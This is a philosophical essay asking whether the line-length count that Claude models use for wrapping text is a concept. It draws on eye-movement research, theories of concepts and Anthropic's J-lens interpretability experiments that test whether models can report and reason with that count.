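The analogy holds in several ways. Readers make about four saccades a second without deciding to, and Claude updates its line count on nearly every token. Both processes are specialised, with the count mainly affecting line breaks, at least in ordinary text. Both also normally go unreported. The line count is usually absent from the J-space, the part of a model's activations that Anthropic's researchers think holds what the model can report.

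Saccades also become less accurate as they get longer, much as Claude's count features cover wider ranges at higher counts. This is weak evidence that the count is machinery rather than a concept, because people's sense of number also becomes less precise for larger numbers, and people can easily talk about how many things they see.

The analogy shows that two states can represent the same quantity when only one of them is a concept. Readers have a concept of word length and can count the letters in a word. Their visual system also estimates word lengths to guide the eyes, but this estimate isn't their concept. Claude's early count could likewise be separate from whatever concept of line length it uses in discussion.

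However, what people understand and want has a lot of influence on their eye movements, even though they can report little about how those movements are controlled. Reichle and colleagues describe a study by Yarbus in which people looked at different parts of a painting depending on what he had asked them about it. Meaning can also affect fixations quickly. Readers pause at "carrot" in a sentence about using a pump to inflate one, and usually look back to see whether they have misunderstood.

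Claude's early count seems less open to such influence, since the first two layers produce it before the model has had much chance to understand an instruction. This doesn't make the count more like eye control, because the similarity that matters is in how the rest of the system can use the quantity. Eye-movement research can't show whether Claude's count is equally unavailable to the rest of the model.

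### Reading a page and filling one

Saccades control which text a reader takes in, while the line count helps determine what Claude writes. Unlike a misplaced saccade, a wrong count can change the text itself by putting a line break in the wrong place.

This difference matters less than it seems. Tongue movements affect what other people hear, and we don't regard the quantities that control them as concepts either. The count also affects what part of the network takes in, because it makes the boundary heads attend to the previous line break when a line is nearly full. Attention is probably a better counterpart to gaze than the count is, because it determines which tokens each part of the network reads from.

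A more important difference is that an intended saccade length is a kind of command. If the eyes land short, the command wasn't carried out, but it didn't misdescribe anything. The line count describes the text and can be wrong about it. In this respect it is more like the visual estimate of where the next word begins and ends, which is also part of eye control but isn't a command.

Claude also uses the line count to work out whether the next word will fit, which readers don't have to do because the lines on a printed page are already broken. Someone writing a birthday card by hand does have to do this, so that comparison, which Gurnee and colleagues draw, is closer. Both the writer and Claude compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. The researchers also compare the features that detect an approaching margin with *boundary cells*, neurons that fire when an animal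 is at a particular distance from a wall. They call their biological analogies imperfect.

The birthday card example supports the machinery view only when the writer isn't thinking about the space, which is usually the case. But a writer who notices that "congratulations" won't fit can easily think about the problem, and can write smaller, split the word, choose a shorter one or ask whether there is another card. They can do this before writing the word, and can consider several possible words in turn. People can't think through the length of their next saccade in anything like this way.

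The writer's automatic estimate may never become a thought, and noticing the problem may produce a separate judgement, as Stich suggested about the enlarged pupils in Hess's photographs. Even so, the information is available to the writer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses a very general mechanism, which would take the probability of every word too long for the line and give it to the line break. Claude's predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without line breaks, so it doesn't seem to work this way. This is some evidence that its comparison is narrower than that of a writer, who could check each candidate word against the space left. But the result concerns how Claude chooses the next token, and a model might still be able to use the quantity when someone asks about it.

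On its own, the eye-movement analogy shows only that a system can represent a quantity, keep it up to date and depend on it for a skilled performance without having a concept of it. This is enough to reject the inference from "Claude represents line length and uses it" to "Claude has line length as a concept", at least for anyone who agrees that readers have no concept of their intended saccade lengths. The count may be like those lengths, or it may be more like the space on a birthday card, which people usually ignore but can think about when they need to. Which it resembles more depends on what else Claude can do with it.

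## Accounts of concepts that admit bookkeeping variables

Evans and Stich set strict requirements for concepts. Most people who write about concepts in neural networks set much weaker ones, and the line count in Claude 3.5 Haiku easily qualifies as a concept on some of their accounts. The difficulty is to include the count without also including states that nobody would want to call concepts.

### Any feature that people can describe

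The loosest usage treats every interpretable feature as a concept. Feldhus and Kopf require only that a learned pattern have a description humans can understand. They place concepts on a scale from word beginnings, through grammatical roles such as direct objects, to categories such as the names of capital cities. "Characters so far on this line" is such a description, so the character count would be a concept near the low end of the scale, close to word beginnings.

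Even this usage doesn't clearly include the count. Feldhus and Kopf think their notion aligns with that of Dalvi and colleagues, who earlier defined concepts as meaningful groups of words that share a linguistic relationship. The words that end at the 42nd character of a line don't form such a group, because they could be any words.

A bigger problem with making concepts depend on descriptions is that a network could gain concepts without changing. Researchers now often have a language model write the description of a neuron or feature. In the most common automated check, another model uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of a text. Feldhus and Kopf report that when Bills and colleagues did this for GPT-2 XL, only 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. If a good description made something a concept, a better describer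 could turn more of these neurons into concepts. Similarly, it would be strange to say that Claude's line-break features became concepts on the day Gurnee and colleagues worked out what they were.

Calling a bookkeeping variable a concept is harmless as shorthand. It means that people have found a label for part of a network, but it leaves open what the network can do with that part.

### One feature for many manifestations

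Beckmann and Queloz have a more substantial theory. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model forms features that connect diverse manifestations of a single entity or property.
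- *State-of-the-world understanding*: it learns facts that connect these features, and keeps track of changes in the world.
- *Principled understanding*: it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them.

They describe features as functionally analogous to human concepts, which is weaker than saying that the two are the same.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would do that too, so they also want the feature to be specific, activating most strongly only when this bridge is present. On some theories of concepts, the feature must also have a causal role that helps explain the model's success, and it must be possible to misapply it. When researchers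 fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

The line count does well on most of these tests. It has a causal role, can be wrong, and is specific to within several characters. The count lies along a curve, while Beckmann and Queloz mostly discuss features that are directions. They note, however, that movement through an angle can also carry meaning.

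It is less clear that the count connects *diverse manifestations*. It groups lines that share no words, so it covers many different instances of one property, but they all reach the model as a run of tokens after a line break. The bridge feature connects different ways of presenting one thing. The equivalent for line length would be a state that responded to a line of 42 characters, to the phrase "a 42-character line", and to a programmer's complaint that a line is four characters over a limit of 38. Gurnee and colleagues don't report testing for such a state, and the early count probably isn't one, because the counting heads work from token lengths. The count therefore fits the wording of the definition better than it fits the bridge example.

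Beckmann and Queloz also think that grasping a concept involves connecting it to others. Someone who doesn't connect "bachelor" with "unmarried" hasn't grasped what a bachelor is. In a model, a "cat" feature can activate features for mammals and fur. The line count has some connections of this kind, but only to other lengths. The curve places neighbouring lengths next to each other, and the boundary heads relate each length to a width.

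The line-breaking mechanism as a whole has a better claim to principled understanding. A model that had memorised when a line is nearly full would need an entry for every pair of count and width. For widths up to 150, with the count never greater than the width, that makes

150 × 151 / 2 = 11,325 entries

The boundary heads replace this table with a rotation that works for any width. Gurnee and colleagues add that the algorithm generalises to other separators, such as double line breaks or vertical bars, because the part of the head that compares positions is independent of the part that copies the separator.

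This is awkward for Beckmann and Queloz, whose hierarchy builds principled understanding on top of conceptual understanding. If the mechanism counts as principled understanding, the quantities it uses should be concepts. Alternatively, a model can apply a compact rule without having concepts of the quantities in it, as Budding's account of tacit knowledge allows. That seems more plausible, since there is very good evidence for the rule but little evidence that the count has any wider role.

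The count can't be ruled out as a concept just because it exists only to improve the prediction of line breaks, though this is a common objection. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learns any distinction, including the one between the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, only if it helps with prediction. The count and the bridge distinction have the same origin, so that origin can't show that only one of them is a concept. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for concluding from a model's training objective that all the model does is predict tokens.

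### Abilities to sort and respond

Some philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, treat a concept as an ability rather than an item in the mind. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some conclusions about them. Beckmann and Queloz borrow a related idea from Ruth Millikan, *same-tracking*, which means recognising the same thing each time one encounters it.

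On this view, concepts are abilities, so the curve in Claude's residual stream can't be a concept, though it could be the mechanism behind one. We should therefore look at what Claude can do, and it can certainly sort lines by whether the next word fits.

Being able to sort things isn't enough for having a concept, or a smoke alarm would have the concept of smoke. An alarm responds the same way every time, whereas someone with the concept can open a window, look for the fire or check the toaster. A reasonable requirement is that the same sorting ability should support different responses, depending on what else the thinker knows.

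Claude meets this requirement in a small way. The features that detect an approaching margin are active whatever the next word is. Later in the network, one family of features is active when the next token would exceed the limit and raises the probability of a line break. Another is active when the token would only just fit and lowers that probability. The same estimate of remaining space can therefore lead to opposite responses, but both concern where the line should end. If Claude could do nothing else with line length, it would have at most a concept of whether a word fits.

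On the ability view, Claude could also have a concept of line length that doesn't involve the early count. If Claude could judge and compare lengths by adding up the letters in words, it would have the ability, even though a different mechanism breaks its lines. We could then say that Claude has the concept without saying that the bookkeeping variable is one.

### Infants, pigeons and approximate number

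Cognitive scientists have had a similar dispute about the sense of number. People and many animals have an *approximate number system*, which quickly estimates how many items are in a collection without counting. Under *Weber's law*, how reliably the system distinguishes two numbers depends on their ratio, so 8 and 16 are as easy to tell apart as 12 and 24. Psychologists call such approximate representations *analogue magnitudes*.

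Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that these representations are conceptual, even in infants, because "approximately 10" can't be defined in terms of sensory properties such as shape, colour or movement, and because the representations have a central role in thought and action. For example, infants can remember the crackers in each of two buckets and use those memories to choose which bucket to crawl to.

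Carey accepts that the number system resembles perception in other ways. It is innate and specialised, and it represents larger numbers with larger internal quantities, much like a number line. On her account, a state can be conceptual even if it is specialised and imprecise. It also wouldn't matter that Claude learned its count, because she treats innateness and conceptual content as separate questions.

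Carey's account is less favourable to the line count than it first appears, because her two reasons are harder to apply to Claude. It is unclear what the sensory properties of a token would be, but token length is a good candidate, since a token's starting vector already carries it. The line count could then be defined in sensory terms, as the sum of the token lengths since the last line break. "Approximately 10" can't be defined in terms of any single sense, because it applies to tones as well as dots. The line count is closer to a perceived length or loudness, which Carey mentions as magnitudes that work much like number but doesn't offer as examples of concepts. Nor has anyone shown that the count has a central role by showing that Claude can hold two line counts in mind and choose between them, as the infants do with the crackers.

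The shape of the representation doesn't help much in deciding whether the line count is a concept. Gurnee and colleagues note that similar rippled curves occur for what they call "ordinal concepts", and cite work that found them for colours, dates and the years of the 20th century. The representation of years also becomes less precise along the curve. People can surely have concepts of years, so neither the curve nor the falling precision rules out the line count as a concept. But the position vectors in GPT-2 have a similar shape, and few people would call those concepts.

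#### Beck's argument from recombination

Beck (2011) uses evidence from cognitive science in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* to argue that some states outside perception can't recombine freely, and so have nonconceptual content. Clarke (2023) explains how this argument applies to number in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*. Xu and Spelke showed six-month-old infants displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. The infants then looked longer at 4 or 16 dots, but not 12. Other infants, who had seen 16 dots, looked longer at 8 or 32, but not 12 or 24. They seemed to need a ratio of at least 1:2 to tell two numbers apart. An infant might therefore be able to represent 8 as less than 16, and 12 as less than 24, but not 12 as less than 16. If so, the infant's representations of 12 and 16 don't recombine freely.

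Clarke objects that this treats the ratio as a threshold below which infants can't tell numbers apart at all. The evidence suggests that performance declines smoothly. In one experiment, five-year-olds were more accurate at a ratio of 4:7 than at 4:6, and more accurate at 4:6 than at 4:5, with no obvious sudden drop. In another, adults could distinguish 50 from 51 better than chance, given enough trials. A model with a smooth decline predicted the results of 398 of the 410 participants significantly better than one in which people eventually give up and guess.

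A simple calculation shows how an experiment could miss this. Suppose each estimate of a number n has normally distributed noise with standard deviation w × n. The chance of correctly judging which of two numbers, a and b, is larger is then

P = Φ(|a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. If w is 0.5, an infant would be right about 81% of the time for 8 and 16, and for 12 and 24. For 12 and 16 the figure is 66%, which is worse but still well above chance. With few trials, it could easily look like a failure.

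According to Clarke, Beck has since acknowledged the problem with his reading of Weber's law. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies to Beck differently, arguing that animals such as pigeons probably lack numerical concepts but could have "numerical-ish" ones, which represent amounts and might still recombine freely.

Similar reasoning applies to Claude's line count, which is typically off by about five characters. If two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of that size, a system that compared them would correctly identify the longer of two lines with 42 and 52 characters about 92% of the time. For lines of 42 and 43 characters, it would be right only 56% of the time, and it would take several hundred comparisons to distinguish this from chance. The count's imprecision is therefore no reason to deny that it is a concept, though this doesn't establish whether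 anything in Claude uses the count to make such comparisons.

Clarke also gives evidence that approximate number representations combine with others. He thinks each has one part that picks out a collection and another that gives its number. People's eyes made fewer and longer saccades when they were asked which of two collections covered a larger area than when they were asked which had more items. This suggests that they had picked out the collections before estimating either quantity. Children can also do arithmetic with these estimates. Five-year-olds watched two groups of blue dots disappear behind a block, and could then judge whether there were more blue dots in total or more red dots on the screen.

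Claude's line breaking is a problem of the same form, because it has to work out whether the current line plus the next word would be longer than the line width. But the number system is much more versatile:

| | Approximate number system | Line count in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Collections of dots, sequences of tones | The current line |
| Operations | Comparison, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Comparison with the line width to find the remaining space |
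| Uses | Looking, choosing, answering questions | Breaking lines, possibly comparing their lengths |
| Illusions | Circles joined by thin lines look fewer, even to people who know about the illusion | Lines seem to start at an inserted @@ |

Pylyshyn's test would also exclude the number system, since knowing about the illusions doesn't remove them. Anyone who agrees with Carey should therefore not reject the line count just because instructions can't influence it. Its limited range of uses is a better reason to reject it.

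There may also be no sharp boundary between perception and higher thought. *architecture of higher thought* (2020) points out that the number system doesn't belong to any one sense, yet it falls far short of what an adult can do with numbers. The mind seems to have many intermediate systems like this. The line count could be intermediate too, though it is closer to perception because it is tied to a single kind of input.

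### What a permissive account should exclude

A permissive account of concepts has to exclude something, or calling the line count a concept would be uninformative. Three other kinds of internal state in language models are useful test cases.

Many transformers have a few activations that are enormously larger than the rest. Setting them to zero can ruin the model's output, but at the tokens where they occur, their values hardly change from one text to another. They therefore carry almost no information about the text and fail Harding's Information condition, so on Harding's account, causal importance isn't enough to make something a concept.

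*Attention sinks* are harder to exclude. Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text, even when it has nothing to do with what follows. The usual explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to one, so when there is nothing useful to copy, the weight has to go somewhere harmless. A feature that marks the first token would be easy to describe and would group texts with no word in common, so it is a concept on the loosest usage. Beckmann and Queloz can exclude it, because they want a feature's role to explain the model's success at something related to what the feature represents. Another harmless token would work as a sink too, so the first token's position doesn't explain why it is useful as one.

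However, a sink can come to measure something. In the toy version of Claude's counting heads, each new token takes a share α of the attention from the last line break, so the weight left there after j tokens is 1 − jα. If α is 0.1, this is 0.6 after four tokens. Attention rests on the line break much as it does on a sink, but the rest of the network now uses the amount that has moved away. We therefore can't exclude sinks by listing the kinds of component that never represent anything.

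The hardest case is neurons near the end of a network that regulate the model's confidence. They make the probabilities of the possible next tokens more even or less even, while barely changing their order. Their activity varies and affects the output, and the resulting confidence can be too high or too low. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models may have features for their confidence in an answer, so they might accept these neurons too.

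Requiring that a concept combine with other representations to produce a result would exclude confidence neurons, which adjust the output directly. The line count would still qualify because the model compares it with the line width. A confidence feature would also qualify if the model used it together with the question to decide whether to answer.

That requirement excludes sinks and volume controls, but not an ordinary word processor. To wrap text, the program tracks the line's length, compares it with the width and moves the next word down if it doesn't fit. Its count varies, can be wrong if the program has a bug, and combines with another quantity to produce a result. Nobody thinks that the program has a concept of line length. Claude learned to do this and the word processor didn't, but it is hard to see why learning alone should turn the same computation into a concept. A defender of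 the permissive view would do better to require more varied uses, or connections to concepts other than lengths, though this would bring the view much closer to the strict accounts.

### Dropping the word "concept"

There may be no single correct account of concepts. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that psychologists use "concept" for several different kinds of stored knowledge. *Prototypes* describe what members of a category are typically like, *exemplars* are memories of particular members, and *theories* explain why members have the properties they do. Because these have so little in common, Machery thinks that "concept" doesn't name a single natural kind and that psychology should stop using the term.

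He also argues that philosophers and psychologists are often answering different questions. Philosophers such as Evans want to know what it takes to be able to think about something, while psychologists want to know what knowledge people rely on when they categorize things or reason about them. If he is right, some of the disagreement between strict and permissive accounts is only apparent.

Carey keeps the word "concept" for the units of thought. She thinks that prototypes, exemplars and theories account for only part of a concept's content, which also depends on what the concept refers to. The line count doesn't fit any of Machery's three kinds. "About 42 characters so far" is a momentary reading, not stored knowledge about lines. Claude's weights store something closer to a procedure for taking the reading.

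Without the word "concept", researchers would describe what the variable measures, how precisely it does so, what it combines with and which outputs it affects. They would still disagree about evidence, such as whether replacing the count would change Claude's answer to a question about length, but they would no longer have to argue about whether such a change was enough to make the count a concept.

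This proposal has limits. Machery based his argument on decades of research on people, and nobody has a comparable classification of the internal states of language models. We also can't assess the claim that models think in human concepts without deciding what "concept" means. But we would lose very little by not calling the line count a concept, because we already have a direct description of it. The word would add to that description only if it implied that Claude could use the count for purposes other than breaking lines.

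## Testing whether a model can report and reason with the count

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can use the length of a line for anything besides breaking it. The model could wrap a text, say how long a line was, and use that length in a further step, but it seems to rely on a different internal state when asked about the length than when wrapping text.

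### The Jacobian lens

The experiment uses the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, the entries give how much each number in the final layer's vector changes when a number in an earlier layer's vector changes slightly. The researchers computed these tables for a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each. They then averaged them over the samples, over the positions t where the change is made, and over the positions t′ from t onwards where it has an effect:

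J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then by W, the model's own output matrix, which gives every token a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive values that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest values are the ones the activation most disposes the model to say. Averaging helps because a state might lead to "forty" in a single text for a reason specific to that text. If a direction leads to "forty" across many texts, it is more likely to be a general disposition to say it.

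Each token's direction is its *J-lens vector*. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce practically any activation. The *J-space* is therefore limited to activations that combine only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

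Sonnet 4.5 seems to report from the J-space part of its representation, although that part holds only 6% or 7% of the variance. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into the J-space part and the remainder. Swapping one item's J-space part for another's brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

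In most of the experiments, the researchers *swap* one J-lens vector for another. If the activation contains an amount c(s) of the vector v(s) for one token and an amount c(t) of the vector v(t) for another, the swap gives

h(swapped) = h + (c(s) − c(t)) × (v(t) − v(s))

If an activation had 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", swapping the two amounts would give it 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leave the rest unchanged. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6.

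### Three tasks on the same text

The line-length experiment used eleven passages of several lines each. The model had to continue the passage with suitable line breaks, give the number of characters in a line, or give only the first letter of that number. The researchers then repeated each task while swapping the numbers 40 to 49 for 60 to 69 at every position. For one passage, the results were:

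| Task | Positions with a number among the top three lens tokens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right column | Same line break |
| Give the length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages gave similar results. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers almost never appeared in the lens while the model wrapped text, and appeared most often in the first-letter task. The answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not.

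The first-letter task is the most informative of the three because the model never says the number. The lens detects what the model is disposed to say, so a number would probably appear there just before the model said it. In this task, the model represents the length and uses it for something else, which partly meets Stich's requirement that beliefs be inferentially integrated.

The task is also rather coarse. Numbers in the fifties begin with F too, and those in the seventies with S, so a rough idea of the length would often be enough. The direct question is a finer test. The swap should have turned 46 into 66 there, but the model answered 65. Perhaps the answer depends on several neighbouring numbers that are active together.

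The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks. A swap exchanges two amounts, and if both are close to zero, it hardly changes the activation. No number was prominent in the lens during wrapping, so both amounts may have been small. A better test would be to add the vector for "65" at full strength while the model wraps text and see whether the line break moves.

#### When the word is present but not used

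The researchers also ran an experiment in which the relevant word was in the lens during every task. They gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. With a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
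| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task, but changing it mattered only when the model had to name the language or infer something from it. So finding a word in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

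This experiment avoids the problem of swapping something that isn't there. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still take the language directly from the unchanged Spanish text before them when it continued the passage. It could have done the same when asked to name the language, yet it answered "French". The model evidently gets the language from different places in the two tasks.

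### Counting on instruction

The model can also bring a line's length into the J-space when told to, without having to answer a question. In one trial, the researchers asked it to count the characters in each line silently. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "lines", "sentence" and "length" in the earlier layers, then "forty" in the intermediate ones, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Without such an instruction, the correct number almost never appeared.

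The researchers compared this with two other tasks, in which the model copied an unrelated sentence while thinking about something like citrus fruits or working out 3² − 2. Just mentioning the topic made it appear in the lens nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the topic made little difference compared with mentioning it, though calling the topic irrelevant made it appear less often. This kind of priming can't explain the silent counts, because the instruction to count doesn't contain the answer.

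How well silent counting worked depended heavily on the wording. On Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true line width exactly. These percentages are surprisingly high if its count is as imprecise as the one Gurnee and colleagues found when they probed Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was typically off by five characters. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of five, only about 8% of the numbers would be exactly right. Opus 4.5 may have a better automatic count than Haiku, or the probes may have missed some of the precision in Haiku's. Otherwise, Opus 4.5 must be refining the count or using another method when someone asks it to count.

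#### What instructions leave unchanged

A model that can call up a word cannot necessarily change the underlying representation. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured how strongly "python" appeared in the lens, and they also used a probe for Python code with its J-space part removed. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capitalization.

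The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

If line length works the same way, telling the model to imagine that a 42-character line has 60 characters should make "60" appear in the lens and leave the automatic count unchanged. Pylyshyn would then call the count cognitively impenetrable, but the model could still think about the line's length.

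Models can sometimes report a state that an experimenter has implanted. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the prompt. It named the implanted concept in most trials. They also found a small group of attention heads that carry J-space content between token positions. Disabling these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads. A natural follow-up would be to disable the same heads in the line-length experiment. If the model still wrapped lines but could no longer report the count, we would have better evidence that wrapping and reporting rely on different parts of the network.

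### The same count or a new one

When the model outputs "46", the number could come directly from the automatic count. It could also come from a separate process that adds up the lengths of the words on the line without using that count.

The model seems to have two states. It wraps text correctly when no number appears in the lens, so the number that appears there when someone asks is an additional state. It is still unclear whether the model derives that number from the automatic count.

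The best evidence that a model uses the same count for explicit judgments as for wrapping text is the @@ illusion, since Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of error in both tasks when it explicitly compared two lines and when it wrapped text. A separate process could be misled by @@ in the same way, but that would be something of a coincidence. However, the accuracy of Opus 4.5's silent counts suggests that a second process may contribute. The numbers close to 40 in the lens are poor evidence that the source is a rough estimate, because near misses such as 26 and 29 also appeared alongside 21 when Sonnet 4.5 worked out 4 + 17, which is an exact sum.

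Researchers could address this directly with the test of access proposed earlier, by replacing the early count and then asking the model for the length. An answer between the true length and the substituted one would suggest that the model combines the automatic count with another method.

#### Redescription

In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described something similar in children. She argued that a child who has mastered a task often has a procedure that works well but that the rest of the child's mind can't use. When she asked children to draw a man or a house that doesn't exist, the younger ones mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left one out. Older children moved parts around or added parts from something else, such as wings on a house. The younger children could draw an ordinary house, but they couldn't separate the steps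 of their procedure and recombine them.

She called the change *representational redescription*. The mind re-encodes the procedure's information in a new format that other processes can use, and keeps the original procedure. The line count seems to fit this description well. Anthropic's researchers likewise think the J-space re-encodes such content in a verbal format, instead of pointing to where it already is. They leave open whether the result represents the earlier state or is just a more accessible representation of the line.

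Redescription in Karmiloff-Smith's sense is a lasting change as a child develops, whereas Claude produces the number afresh for each question. Only the ability to produce it lasts, and the model presumably acquired that in training. One could look for her sequence by testing saved copies of a model from different stages of training, to see whether it was already good at wrapping text before it could say how long a line was.

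#### Concepts as an interface

In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that minds contain specialised systems, each good at one kind of problem, as well as a general capacity for reasoning. On his view, concepts connect the two. A thinker can use them to take information from one specialised system, combine it with information from others, and draw on further systems to work out what follows.

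On this account, the early count is part of a special-purpose system and isn't a concept. The "46" in the J-space is a much better candidate, since the model can say it or work out how it is spelled. This seems the most reasonable description of the evidence so far, if the "46" comes from the automatic count. If it comes from a separate process, Claude may still have a concept of line length, but that concept would be unconnected to the bookkeeping variable.

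Shea's account also raises the question of whether information can travel in the other direction, from a number in the J-space to the mechanism that breaks lines. Instructions probably come too late to change the early count, but the model decides in much later layers whether to break the line, and a number could still influence that decision. To test this, one could tell the model to keep its lines under 40 characters, without showing it any wrapped text, and then swap the forties in the J-space for sixties. Longer lines would show that a number in the J-space can guide the wrapping.

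### What the lens can miss

A number's absence from the lens's output is evidence about the model only if the lens would have found the number had it been there. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a good count after the first couple of layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the lens is least reliable where that count forms. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether these early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain something like that which the lens fails to read.

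Later work has made some progress on this. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the R-lens, a variant that Blank and colleagues designed to read early layers better. However, the R-lens also scores vocabulary tokens. The early count might have no direction that corresponds to "42", in which case no lens of this kind would find it.

There is also reason to expect the lens to miss the count even in later layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions along which a small change grows in a consistent way as it passes through the network. The line count matters mainly near the end of a line in wrapped text, and a higher count makes a break more likely at one line width but not at another. Its average effect on any particular word across ordinary documents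 is probably tiny, so to some extent the method excludes the count by design. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the model can't freely use a state that affects only one decision in one kind of text.

#### Words and numbers

The lens is also limited because it has vectors only for single tokens. When the model was asked about a process whose name is "photosynthesis", the lens showed only the fragment "phot". The researchers built two extensions for longer expressions. One averages the model's activations just before it would output a given word, and the other trains additional models to propose whole phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* instead uses the lens to find a likely first token and then completes the expression.

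This limitation affects how we should read the claim that bookkeeping features lie outside the J-space. The researchers' examples include a feature for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. They say that such features "encode no nameable concept", but their own descriptions name them in several words. Some of these features may be outside the J-space because English has no short word for them. This can't be the whole explanation for line length, because suitable numbers are available and do appear when someone asks.

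The lens is also less reliable for numbers than for many other things. The researchers tested whether a single swap, such as replacing France with China, would correctly change the answers to several questions, such as those about the country's capital, language and continent. This worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words, although doubling the strength of the swap sometimes helped with number words. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the J-lens vectors. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space, but the 2 it multiplied by never did.

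Swaps worked well in the line-length experiment but failed with number words. The line-length experiment replaced ten two-digit numbers at once and used lengths that were clearly present in the lens, and swaps generally succeed more often when the original concept is strongly present. The failure with number words therefore doesn't overturn the line-length results, but the same method may not work for smaller numbers.

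#### Which line has 46 characters?

A list of tokens doesn't show how they are related. If "46", "line" and "password" all appear in the lens, 46 could be the number of characters in the line or in the password. This matters for Evans's Generality Constraint, which concerns thoughts that attribute a property to a particular thing.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) studies this problem in the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT by testing whether the model keeps track of which thing fills which role. When the experimenters deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors at the token for the thing, the measured deficit was 0.28, well above their preset threshold of 0.05. Two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, gave 0.33 and 0.30. Deleting random directions did less harm each time. The J-space therefore seems to help the model keep track of what goes with what, even though a list of tokens doesn't show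 this. Researchers could use the same approach to check whether a length in the J-space belongs to the right line.

#### Two different models

Gurnee and colleagues traced the automatic count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the three-task experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5. We can reasonably assume that Sonnet wraps text in a similar way, since T-Tech found similar curves in several open models. But researchers would have to locate the count in Sonnet before they could replace it and read the lens in the same experiment.

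Anthropic has published code for the lens, and ready-made lenses exist for some open models. Researchers outside the company could therefore choose an open model that wraps text well, find its count, and run the three tasks on it. This would be more convincing than another experiment on a Claude model, because anyone could check the result.

### Commentaries and replications

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory behind the paper's title. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work without awareness, and we become conscious of information when it enters a *global workspace* that makes it available to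 all of them.

Dehaene and Naccache say of line length that "the same information" moves from automatic processing into an accessible form when a task requires it. This is a fair description if "the same information" means the number of characters on the line, but the evidence doesn't show that one internal state moved from one place to another.

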